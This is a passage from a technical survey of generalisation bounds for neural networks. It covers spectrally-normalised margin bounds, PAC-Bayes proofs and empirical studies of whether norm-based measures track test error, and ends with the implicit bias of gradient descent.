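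The next step is to approximate a single layer. A *cover* at scale $\epsilon$ is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\epsilon$ of one on the list, measured on the sample. It lets us count an infinite class as if it were finite. Suppose that a layer's $(2,1)$ norm (measured from its reference matrix) is at most $a$, and that the data entering it have Frobenius norm at most $b$. The layer's output is a weighted average of simple building blocks, each of which uses a single weight. If we draw $k$ blocks at random from this average and take their mean, the expected squared error is at most $a^2b^2/k$, so $k=a^2b^2/\epsilon^2$ blocks are enough for accuracy $\epsilon$. A layer of width $h$ has at most $2h^2$ different blocks, which gives at most $(2h^2)^k$ approximations. The logarithm of that number is

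$$\frac{a^2b^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln(2h^2).$$

The number of weights, $h^2$, now appears only inside a logarithm, so from this step on the bound depends more on the size of the weights than on their number.

The proof covers the first layer, then covers the second layer's outputs for each approximate first layer, and so on through the network. The number of approximate networks is the product of the numbers for the separate layers, so the logarithms add. An error of $e$ entering layer $i$ becomes at most $\|W_i\|_2\,e+\epsilon_i$ when it leaves, where $\epsilon_i$ is the new error from that layer's cover. The later layers then magnify this error by their spectral norms. The allowed error must be divided among the layers, and the division that minimises the total count produces the exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ in the theorem. Bartlett's 1996 analysis of two-layer networks inspired this layer-by-layer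 induction.

The argument so far concerns real-valued scores, but the theorem is about wrong labels. A tiny change in the scores can flip a label, so a cover of the scores need not be a cover of the errors. The *ramp loss* solves this problem. It is 1 if the network gives the wrong label, 0 if the margin is at least $\gamma$, and decreases linearly in between. It is never below the classification error, and moving the scores by $\epsilon$ changes it by at most $2\epsilon/\gamma$. A cover of the scores at scale $\epsilon$ therefore gives a cover of the losses at scale $2\epsilon/\gamma$. Dudley's entropy integral combines covers at many scales into a bound on Rademacher complexity, and the general Rademacher bound then limits the probability of a wrong label.

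### From preset limits to learned weights

The argument above assumes that limits on the norms were chosen before training. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) point out in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* that practical training usually has no such limits, so nobody knows in advance which norms it will produce. Another union bound, over norm levels, solves this problem.

For a single norm, let level $k$ contain all networks whose norm is below $k/d$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$ We apply the theorem to each level separately, allowing level $k$ a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the theorem holds at every level at once. After training, we measure the norm and use the lowest level that contains it. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky do this for all the norms and the margin together.

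Splitting the failure probability across norm levels loosens the bound only slightly. A network at level 1,000 gets about a millionth of the total, which adds 13.8 to $\ln(1/\delta)$. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the last term of the Rademacher bound rises from 1.9 to 3.7 percentage points. Each extra norm adds a similar logarithm under the square root.

The final bound is computed from the learned weights, but it is still a uniform guarantee. The union bound covers every network at every level, so the inequality also holds for the network with the worst test error among all those with the same norms and training margins. If the reference matrices are the initial weights, the formula also depends on where training started, but not on the path it took to the final weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky note that an analysis of whether stochastic gradient descent returns networks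 with large margins is missing.

### A proof that perturbs the weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) reaches a similar bound without covers. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every trained weight, and uses the resulting distribution as $Q$ in a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior $P$ is a Gaussian with the same $\sigma$, centred at zero. The divergence between $Q$ and $P$ is at most $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $w$ is the vector of all the trained weights. More noise makes this smaller, so the aim is to add as much noise as possible without changing the network's outputs too much.

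The margin determines how much noise the network can tolerate. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on all possible inputs. The difference between any two scores then moves by less than $\gamma/2$. If the original network mislabels an input, the perturbed network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on that input. If the perturbed network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the original has a margin below $\gamma$ on it. These two facts link the error of the perturbed network, which PAC-Bayes theory bounds, to the error of the original network, which people use.

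What remains is to limit how far the noise moves the scores. If the noise matrix $U_i$ in each layer has spectral norm at most $\|W_i\|_2/d$, the output changes by at most

$$e\,B\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\,\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2},$$

where $e\approx2.718$ comes from $(1+1/d)^d\le e$. A Gaussian noise matrix of width $h$ has spectral norm of order $\sigma\sqrt h$, up to a logarithm. Setting the change equal to $\gamma/4$ gives the largest permitted $\sigma$, and substituting it into the divergence gives

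$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2h\ln(dh)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}+\ln\frac{dn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

The best $\sigma$ depends on the learned spectral norms, but the prior must not depend on them. The paper therefore fixes a grid of values for $\sigma$ in advance and takes a union bound over them. The grid needs about $d\,n^{1/(2d)}$ values, or only 15 for a five-layer network and 60,000 examples. The prior can also be centred on the random initial weights, which again turns the Frobenius norms $\|W_i\|_F$ into distances from initialisation, $\|W_i-W_i^{(0)}\|_F$.

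Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro's proof is shorter than the covering proof, but they acknowledge that their bound is never better than the final version of the covering bound, up to logarithmic factors. They also acknowledge that the two bounds match when all the hidden units in a layer have weight vectors of the same length. The covering bound is tighter when a few units have most of the weight.

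### A worked example

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the PAC-Bayes bound with distances from initialisation limits the gap to

$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i-W_i^{(0)}\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}}.$$

Suppose a network has $d=5$ layers of width $h=1{,}024$, inputs of length $B=10$ and a margin of $\gamma=10$, and is trained on $n=60{,}000$ images. Each layer has spectral norm 2, and its Frobenius distance from initialisation is 5 times that. These numbers are hypothetical.

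- The first factor is $10\cdot5\cdot32/(10\cdot244.9)=0.653$.
- The product of the spectral norms is $2^5=32$.
- The distance term is $\sqrt{5\cdot25}=11.2$.

Multiplied together, these factors give about 234, so the bound is vacuous by a factor of more than 200. Including the constants from the published proof raises the figure to roughly 87,000. Even without those constants, reducing the bound to 1 would require a training set of about 3.3 billion images.

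The covering bound is still too large to be useful in this example. It also gives 234 if every unit in a layer moved equally far from initialisation. If all the movement in each layer was in a single unit, it gives 7.3, still ignoring constants and logarithms.

Depth affects the bounds most because each extra layer adds a factor to the product. Going from five layers to ten, with everything else the same, raises the product from 32 to 1,024 and the PAC-Bayes figure to more than 21,000.

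Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro take the VC bound for such a network to be about $dh/\sqrt n$, which is 21 here. The norm bound is therefore worse than the VC bound it was meant to improve on. They also consider the most optimistic case, in which the ratio $B\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/\gamma$ is about 1. The ratio cannot be much lower, because the network's output vector has length at most $B\prod_i\|W_i\|_2$ and the margin cannot be much larger than that. In this case the norm bound for the example is 7.3, which is better than 21 but still vacuous.

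Even in the optimistic case, the norm bound is tighter than the VC bound only if the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is well below $\sqrt{h/d}$, which is about 14 here. A square matrix of independent Gaussian entries with $h=1{,}024$ has a ratio of about 16. The weights therefore need some structure, such as many similar units or low rank, for the norm bound to be tighter. Measuring the weights' distance from initialisation helps because it subtracts the random part, which has no such structure.

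### Why the bound divides by the margin

Margins and the product of the layers' spectral norms both depend on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network with $d$ layers and no biases (constants added to each unit's weighted sum), multiplying every weight matrix by a positive number $c$ multiplies both quantities by $c^d$ without changing any prediction.

The quotient therefore stays the same:

$$\frac{\prod_i\|cW_i\|_2}{c^d\gamma}=\frac{\prod_i\|W_i\|_2}{\gamma}.$$

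In the example, doubling every layer raises the norm product from 32 to 1,024 and the margin from 10 to 320, so the norm product divided by the margin stays at 3.2. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same point about norm-based measures in general. A norm is meaningful only relative to the scale of the output, which doesn't affect the number of errors.

Rescaling also leaves the ratio $\|W_i\|_F/\|W_i\|_2$ unchanged, since both norms grow by a factor of $c$. The distance version, $\|W_i-W_i^{(0)}\|_F/\|W_i\|_2$, generally changes if we double the trained weights but keep the initial weights fixed, even though the classifier stays the same. Dividing by the margin removes the effect of scale from the norm product, but not from the distance term.

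Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky found that the spectral norm product of an image classifier kept growing during training after its test error had levelled off, and that dividing by the margin removed this growth. This finding does not establish how well the resulting numbers follow test error across different networks.

### How much of the depth dependence can go?

The factor $2^d$ in the 2015 bound looks too large in simple cases. Suppose the input layer feeds a single ReLU unit, followed by a long chain of single ReLU units with positive weights. However long the chain is, it only multiplies the first unit's output by a constant, so the network is a linear score followed by one ReLU. The factor still doubles with each unit added to the chain, even though the added units don't make the network more complex.

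Golowich and colleagues found a short way to shrink the factor. They keep the peeling argument but apply it to the exponential of the quantity of interest, and take the logarithm at the end. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2. These factors now build up inside the logarithm, where $2^d$ becomes $d\ln2$, and a good choice of scale inside the exponential reduces this to about $\sqrt d$. The Rademacher complexity is then at most

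$$\frac{B\left(\sqrt{2d\ln2}+1\right)\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

For 50 layers the depth factor falls from about $10^{15}$ to 9.3.

"Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks" removes the explicit depth factor under stronger assumptions. Each layer's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm. Suppose the Frobenius norms of all layers multiply to at most $M$ and the spectral norms to at least $\Gamma$. The ratios of the two norms then multiply to at most $M/\Gamma$, so at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$ or less. If $r$ is large, this is close to 1, which makes that layer's matrix almost rank one. Replacing it with an exact rank-one matrix barely changes the network, and everything after that layer becomes a function of a single number. Such functions add little complexity however many layers compute them, so the explicit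 depth factor can be dropped. However, the resulting bound shrinks with the sample size $n$ only as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

Golowich and colleagues describe their assumption as "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product of the norms is at least $2^d$, so the bound still grows exponentially with depth. If every layer's Frobenius norm is 5 times its spectral norm, $M/\Gamma$ is $5^d$ and no layer needs to be close to rank one.

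Lower bounds limit how much better proofs could improve these guarantees. If a bound uses only the norm of each layer, some dependence on the product of the norms is generally unavoidable. If it uses only spectral norms, a factor of $\sqrt h$ is also unavoidable, so the extra Frobenius or $(2,1)$ terms are necessary. Treating the network as an arbitrary function with limited sensitivity to its input removes both depth and width from the bound, but the bound then shrinks only as $n^{-1/D}$ for $D$-dimensional inputs. For 784-pixel images, 60,000 examples reduce it by about 1.4 per cent compared with a single example.

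### Shallow networks measured from initialisation

More recent work has made better use of the distance from initialisation, mostly in networks with one hidden layer. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proved a bound of this kind that does not depend on network size. The bound requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, drop the smoothness condition. Their theorem covers any activation function with a limited slope, including ReLU, and any loss with the same property whose values are bounded. It uses a path norm measured from the initial weights. For a network with $m$ hidden units and one output,

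$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\big\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\big\|_2,$$

where $w_j$ contains the weights into hidden unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ their initial values, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output. If a unit has not moved, it adds nothing to $\kappa$. Up to constants, logarithms and the usual term for $\delta$, the gap is at most

$$\frac{\|v\|_2}{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n a\big(x_i\cdot w_j^{(0)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa\,\|X\|_F}{n},$$

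with $a$ the activation function. The first term is what one would get by leaving the hidden layer at its initial values and training only the output weights. The second is the extra cost of moving the hidden layer.

Earlier path-norm proofs scaled each ReLU unit's weights to length 1 and moved the scale into the next layer. This no longer works after subtracting the initial weights. Lei and Xie instead divide the change in each unit's response since initialisation by the distance its weights have moved. They group the possible distances into ranges, each twice as far out as the one before, and bound the complexity of all the groups together. Because there are $m$ units and only a logarithmic number of ranges, the bound depends on the width only through a logarithm.

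$\kappa$ is never more than its Frobenius counterpart, $\|v\|_2\,\|W-W^{(0)}\|_F$, and it can be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, for instance when all the output weights have the same size and only one hidden unit has moved. At a width of $2^{18}$, this factor is 512. The earlier covering bound and the PAC-Bayes bound can both grow with $\sqrt m$. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with limits on the Frobenius distances, which matches their upper bound on the same class up to logarithms.

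They then computed the bound, with all its constants, for two-layer ReLU networks on two easy tasks, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 in 13,007 MNIST images and telling airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widths ranged from $2^6$ to $2^{18}$ for MNIST and from $2^6$ to $2^{17}$ for CIFAR-10. The bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds they computed did. The widest MNIST network has about 268 million weights, or more than 20,000 per training image, so this is an advance on the worked example above.

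However, a bound below 1 can still be too weak to be useful on these tasks. It limits the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data, so the guarantee on new data is the training loss plus the bound. On a balanced two-class task, guessing is wrong half the time, so this sum must be below 0.5 to guarantee better results than guessing. The ramp loss used here also counts a correct answer as a partial error if its margin is below 1, which makes it harder to get the sum below 0.5.

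The training runs were also short. Lei and Xie used a step size of 0.001 and stopped once the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Networks trained for longer might move further from their initial weights, which would make $\kappa$ larger. The proof also does not carry over directly to deep networks, because it compares each hidden unit's response with its response to the same input at initialisation, and in a deeper network the inputs to the later layers change during training.

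## Do norm and spectral measures track test error?

A bound can be informative even when it is far too large to limit an error rate. Suppose a formula gives 200 for one network and 100 for another. Both values are vacuous, but if networks with higher values regularly have larger generalisation gaps, the formula captures something about generalisation. Conversely, a bound of 30 per cent might hold for every network in a collection without helping to explain why some have lower test error than others.

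Norm bounds mostly fail the first demand. A standard defence is that the constants in the proofs are needlessly large, and that a bound should be judged by whether it depends in the right way on width, depth or sample size. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an empirical claim. It can be tested by ranking trained networks by the bound, because multiplying the bound by a constant doesn't change the ranking.

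### Ranking thousands of trained networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures in the first large study of this kind. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings: depth, width, step size, batch size, dropout, weight decay and the choice of optimiser. Three values for each setting gave $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of photographed house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. Each run stopped when the training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

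Their basic score is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and $\tau$ is the average over all pairs. Without ties, a score of 0.4 means the measure orders 70 per cent of pairs correctly.

This score can be misleading when one setting dominates. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that captured depth perfectly but was otherwise random would get a $\tau$ of 0.362. They therefore also compute a second score, $\Psi$, by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting and averaging the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets a $\Psi$ of 0.11. The table gives both scores for the CIFAR-10 networks and the results for four of the settings.

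| Measure | Depth | Width | Step size | Dropout | $\tau$, all pairs | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0 | 0 | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.718 | −0.833 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.330 | −0.170 | 0.174 | −0.516 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
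| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.270 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound orders only about 23 per cent of pairs correctly, much worse than a coin flip. Its correlation is negative for all seven settings, including the three that the table omits. The theorem gives an upper limit for each network and implies nothing about their order, so these results don't contradict it. But they undermine the defence that the bound has the right dependence and only its constants are wrong.

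Distance from initialisation also tracks test error poorly. Subtracting the initial weights makes the bounds smaller in theory, but here the plain norm of the weights does better, though only slightly better than chance. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, might explain this, but the distance still had a negative correlation among networks trained without it.

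Dropout suggests one reason the norm bounds fail. More dropout usually shrinks the generalisation gap, but in these runs the networks with more dropout also had larger weights. In the norm bounds, larger weights mean greater capacity, so the bounds rise as the gap falls.

The path norm is the exception, with a positive correlation for every setting. Much of its average correlation comes from depth: the average is 0.31 over all seven settings but 0.21 over the six other than depth. For step size, the correlation is close to zero. The best measures overall were instead based on *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises when one perturbs the weights.

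A correlation also doesn't show that a norm affects the gap, since a change in depth might alter both. Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by calculating how much information each measure gives about the order of the gaps when up to two of the settings are already known. The spectral bound scored highest of the measures they tested. This result is compatible with the table because the calculation ignores the sign of the relationship. The spectral bound does contain information about generalisation, but a larger value tends to mean a smaller gap.

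### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging because a good average can hide conditions in which a measure always fails. They argue that if a measure stands for a theory of why networks generalise, it should work under all the conditions the theory covers.

"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Each comparison was between two configurations that differed only in depth, width, step size, training-set size or dataset. Each configuration was trained with ten random seeds, giving 100 pairs of networks per comparison. The *sign-error* is the share of those pairs that the measure ranks in the wrong order, weighted so that differences within sampling noise don't count. A measure's robust score is its highest sign-error over all comparisons.

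After 1.6 million such rankings, no measure had a better robust score than a coin flip. For every one of the 24 there was at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction every time. This is a severe standard, since a single bad comparison out of thousands is enough to fail it. Dziugaite and colleagues use it mainly to find out where the failures are, and the pattern is more informative than the verdict:

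- When the training set grew, most measures moved in the right direction. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mostly for small networks, such as those with two layers and a width of 8.
- When depth changed, most measures failed in many comparisons. On CIFAR-10, none was much better than a coin flip even on average.
- When width changed, the gap itself hardly moved. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise, and every measure failed badly on some of them.
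- When the step size changed, norm-based measures did better than the others.

The result for depth conflicts with the path norm's 0.934 in the earlier study. The two studies sampled different networks. For example, most networks in the first used dropout, and none in the second did. Such a correlation evidently depends on the networks sampled as much as on the measure. Some findings held in both studies, including the path norm's fairly good average and the poor results of spectral measures.

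Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated this type of analysis on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. For the architecture they examined most closely, many measures were no better than chance when the step size varied but much more reliable when weight decay varied. Anyone using a measure to choose between training runs would need to know which setting differs between them.

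### Bounds that grow with more data

Jiang and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed. A bound should shrink as the training set grows. The formulas in the previous section divide by $\sqrt n$, but this doesn't guarantee that the bound shrinks, because the norms in the numerator come from the trained network and can also change with $n$.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured this for fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024, the same size as the hypothetical network in the worked example above. They trained on MNIST samples of different sizes, with a step size of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. Each run stopped once 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10, which makes runs on different amounts of data comparable. As the number of examples $n$ increased,

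- test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$;
- the distance of the weights from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$;
- the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$;
- the covering bound and the PAC-Bayes bound both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$.

With ten times as much data, test error falls by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rise by a factor of 4.8. Someone relying on the bounds would conclude that more data makes the network worse.

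The exponents roughly fit together. If the five layers share the growth of the spectral product equally, each spectral norm grows as $n^{0.2}$. The distance term in the PAC-Bayes bound divides distances by spectral norms, so it grows as $n^{0.4-0.2}=n^{0.2}$. Multiplying by the spectral product and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives

$$n^{\,1+0.2-0.5}=n^{0.7},$$

close to the measured 0.68. Most of the growth comes from the spectral product.

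Neither a larger margin threshold nor squared-error loss stopped the growth, even though weights trained with squared-error loss do not keep growing without limit, whereas with cross-entropy they can. Nagarajan and Kolter also tested whether it would help to measure distance from a better centre than the initial weights. They trained twice from the same starting point on two separate samples, and the distance between the resulting weights also grew with $n$. The region that training reaches therefore gets wider with more data, so no choice of centre would keep all the distances small.

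For a fixed architecture, the crude VC bound shrinks with sample size $n$ as $n^{-0.5}$, close to the observed $n^{-0.43}$ for test error. The norm bounds don't track this decline because they replace the number of weights with quantities that grow with the sample.

The bounds grow with training set size only in some training settings. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behave better with larger batches than with a batch size of 1, which is unusual in practice. In the comparisons by Dziugaite and colleagues, most measures fell as the training set grew. Nagarajan and Kolter nevertheless think that a failure this large points to a fundamental problem, and they prove that uniform convergence fails in certain constructed cases.

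The growing norms also have a more benign interpretation. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, studied a perceptron, a single-layer linear classifier, trained with logistic loss. All training examples influence the solution about equally when the weights are small, but only those nearest the boundary between the classes matter when the weights are very large. Test error is lowest at an intermediate norm, which in their analysis grows in proportion to the number of examples. They found a similar pattern in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, where test error fell early in training as a spectral measure of the weights grew.

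On this account, a network trained on more data can benefit from larger weights. A bound that always increases with the norm will then rise even though the network is improving.

### Similar test error, very different norms

A measure that tracks test error should stay roughly constant when test error does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, checked this by making small changes to training and observing how measures computed from the final weights responded. They focused on the path norm because it had been one of the strongest candidates. Their version squares the weights and divides by $\sqrt n$.

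They trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent, momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) and a step size of 0.01, the path norm started at about $10^5$ and declined steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately, and the same nominal step size, the path norm was near $10^{-1}$ and went up and down as the training set grew. When they reduced Adam's step size to 0.001, the path norm started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error barely changed between the three set-ups.

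The step size can also reverse a trend. With stochastic gradient descent on 10,000 training images, a step size of 0.001 made the path norm fall as the number of wrong labels increased, while a step size of 0.1 made it rise. A researcher who ran only the experiment at 0.1 could easily conclude that the path norm detects noisy labels.

Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. When many weight vectors fit the data, different training procedures can select solutions that minimise different norms. A norm measured after training may then change steadily with sample size for one procedure and level off for another. They offer this as an analogy for deep networks and do not prove that it holds there.

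Measures can also change after training errors reach zero. Stochastic gradient descent reached 100 per cent training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data, and the path norm then slowly declined. Adam, at the same step size, took about 114 passes, and the path norm kept climbing afterwards, rising from about $10^{-2}$ to 1 over the whole run. Cross-entropy loss allows this because it keeps falling if the network's scores get larger, even when no predicted label changes. The distance from initialisation and the overall norm of the weights also rose under Adam but stayed level under stochastic gradient descent.

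Zhang and Louis quantified the instability by taking pairs of runs with test errors within one percentage point of each other, across two datasets and three architectures, and calculating the typical ratio between the two runs' values of each measure. The ratio was 2.9 for the path norm, 4.1 for the Frobenius distance from initialisation, and about $10^{28}$ for the product of spectral norms. The last ratio can be this large because a fourfold difference in every layer compounds to about $10^{30}$ over 50 layers.

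This score covers only networks with nearly equal test error, so it doesn't show how much each measure changes when test error changes. A measure could vary threefold at equal error and still rank networks well if it varied a thousandfold between networks with low and high error. The number of parameters has a perfect stability score because it never changes for a given architecture, but it is a poor guide to generalisation. One PAC-Bayes measure based on the norm of the weights was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it gave almost the same values for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST and FashionMNIST, which are much easier.

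### Inflating the weights without changing the function

Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple example to show why a norm may not track test error. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses the smallest weight vector giving every training example a margin of at least 1. Its error rate has a valid bound proportional to the length of that vector. Multiplying the vector by 10 after training multiplies the bound by 10 but leaves every prediction the same. The length is informative only because of how the training rule sets it, which is why they describe norms as "the effect of the data and SVM interacting".

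Zhang and Louis construct a similar case for deep networks, in which training itself inflates the weights. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. As a result, multiplying all the weights $\theta$ before those layers by a positive number $c$ leaves the function unchanged. The loss $L$ is then the same at $c\theta$ as at $\theta$, but its gradient is $c$ times smaller. If one also multiplies the step size $\eta$ by $c^2$, a gradient step from the enlarged weights gives

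$$c\theta-c^2\eta\,\nabla L(c\theta)=c\theta-c^2\eta\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{c}=c\,\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big),$$

which is exactly $c$ times the result of the ordinary step. The two networks still compute the same function.

Building on earlier work by Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora, Zhang and Louis prove that $c$ can grow throughout training, even when the optimiser uses momentum and weight decay. They compare a run with fixed step size and weight decay to one whose step size increases exponentially and whose weight decay decreases to match. The two runs make identical predictions at every step, but after $t$ steps the second run's weights are $\alpha^{-t}$ times those of the first, for some $\alpha$ slightly below 1. With $\alpha=0.9995$, they are about 149 times as large after 10,000 steps, and a bound that multiplies norms across layers grows by a factor of about 149 for each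 layer.

One experiment used MNIST and a fully connected network with normalisation after each hidden layer. Making the step size grow faster increased the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while test error stayed around 10 per cent.

This result rules out using raw norms for normalised networks, but it doesn't apply to the theorems in the previous section. Those concern networks without normalisation layers, where dividing the norm product by the margin already cancels this kind of rescaling. A standard ResNet-50 has normalisation layers, so some of the path norm's variation between optimisers may also come from rescaling that doesn't change the function.

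### Should a measure respond to the optimiser?

One objection to the whole audit is that the optimiser can influence which function training reaches. A measure unaffected by the optimiser would then miss a real cause of good or bad generalisation, so sensitivity to the optimiser would be an advantage.

Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when the learned function changes in a way that matters. Their complaint is about measures that swing when only the scale of the weights has changed, or after a minor adjustment that leaves test error and predictions essentially the same. The reply is fully convincing for the inflated weights, where the two functions are identical. It is weaker for the comparison of Adam with stochastic gradient descent. Two networks can have the same error rate and make different mistakes, so a change in the measure might reflect a real difference between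 the functions. Even then, the measure would be tracking something other than test error. (Zhang and Louis prefer a marginal-likelihood bound, which doesn't use the trained weights and so cannot register the optimiser's influence at all.)

Weight decay often improves test performance, which is another argument for norms, but this improvement does not show that norms track test error across networks. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that penalising a quantity may improve a particular network in a particular setting, even if the same quantity is a poor guide to which of many trained networks generalises best.

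Their own results suggest that norms track the gap better in combination with sharpness, and better still when the norm measures the function instead of the weights. They took pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap. When they pooled four architectures and measured sharpness with fairly large random perturbations, this happened in 37 per cent of pairs if they measured complexity by the path norm and 28 per cent if they used the product of spectral norms. It happened in only 2 per cent with a *function norm*, the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs.

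Part of that success may come from how Cheng and colleagues define the gap, which is test loss minus training loss. Cross-entropy loss penalises a wrong answer more heavily when the scores are large, so a network with larger scores can have a larger gap in loss without making more mistakes. The function norm also failed in one of their settings, a wide residual network without normalisation layers, where its prediction was wrong in 31 per cent of pairs. None of the alternatives did well there either.

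## What does training choose that capacity leaves open?

Even a linear model with two weights can fit one training example perfectly in infinitely many ways. Let the input be $x=(3,4)$ and the target $y=5$. The model predicts $w\cdot x$, and the loss is half the squared error. Every weight vector on the line $3w_1+4w_2=5$ fits exactly, and different training runs end at different points on that line.

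| Training run | Final weights | Prediction at (3, 4) | Prediction at (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (4, −3) | (4.6, −2.2) | 5 | 25 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (5/7, 5/7) | 5 | 5/7 |

Sign descent moves every weight by the same small amount at each step, and the gradient determines only whether the weight goes up or down. Starting from zero, both weights rise equally until $7w_1=5$.

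The three functions belong to the same class and have zero empirical risk, so a bound that depends only on the class and the sample is the same for all three. Whether any of them is right depends on the true rule. If that rule were $4.6x_1-2.2x_2$, the run from $(4,-3)$ would have reached it exactly.

### Gradient descent and the nearest fit

The gradient of the loss in this example is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$, a multiple of $x=(3,4)$. Each step therefore moves the weights along $(3,4)$ and leaves their component at right angles to it unchanged. The starting weights $(4,-3)$ are at right angles to $(3,4)$, so the final weights are $(4,-3)$ plus the $(0.6,0.8)$ that gradient descent adds.

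With $n$ examples, the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so at every step

$$w_t=w_0+\sum_{i=1}^n a_i x_i .$$

Even if the model has a million weights, training can only adjust the $n$ numbers $a_i$. Exactly one weight vector $\hat w$ of this form fits all the data, and it is the nearest perfect fit to the start. Any other perfect fit is $\hat w+v$ for some $v$ with $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every $i$. Then $v$ is at right angles to $\hat w-w_0$, and by Pythagoras

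$$\|\hat w+v-w_0\|^2=\|\hat w-w_0\|^2+\|v\|^2 .$$

Starting from zero therefore gives the shortest weight vector that fits. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that this result doesn't depend on the step size or the batch size as long as training converges. Momentum doesn't change it either.

Chatterjee and Zielinski's paper on the generalisation mystery gives a small example in which this choice helps. Four training examples each have one private feature and one feature they all share. Setting the four private weights to 1 and the rest to 0 fits the data perfectly, but predicts 0 for a fifth example that has the shared feature and a new private one. Gradient descent starting from zero gives each private feature a weight of 0.2 and the shared feature 0.8, because all four examples push the shared weight in the same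 direction. It then predicts 80 per cent of the correct value for the fifth example. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that deep networks also generalise when the gradients of different examples reinforce one another.

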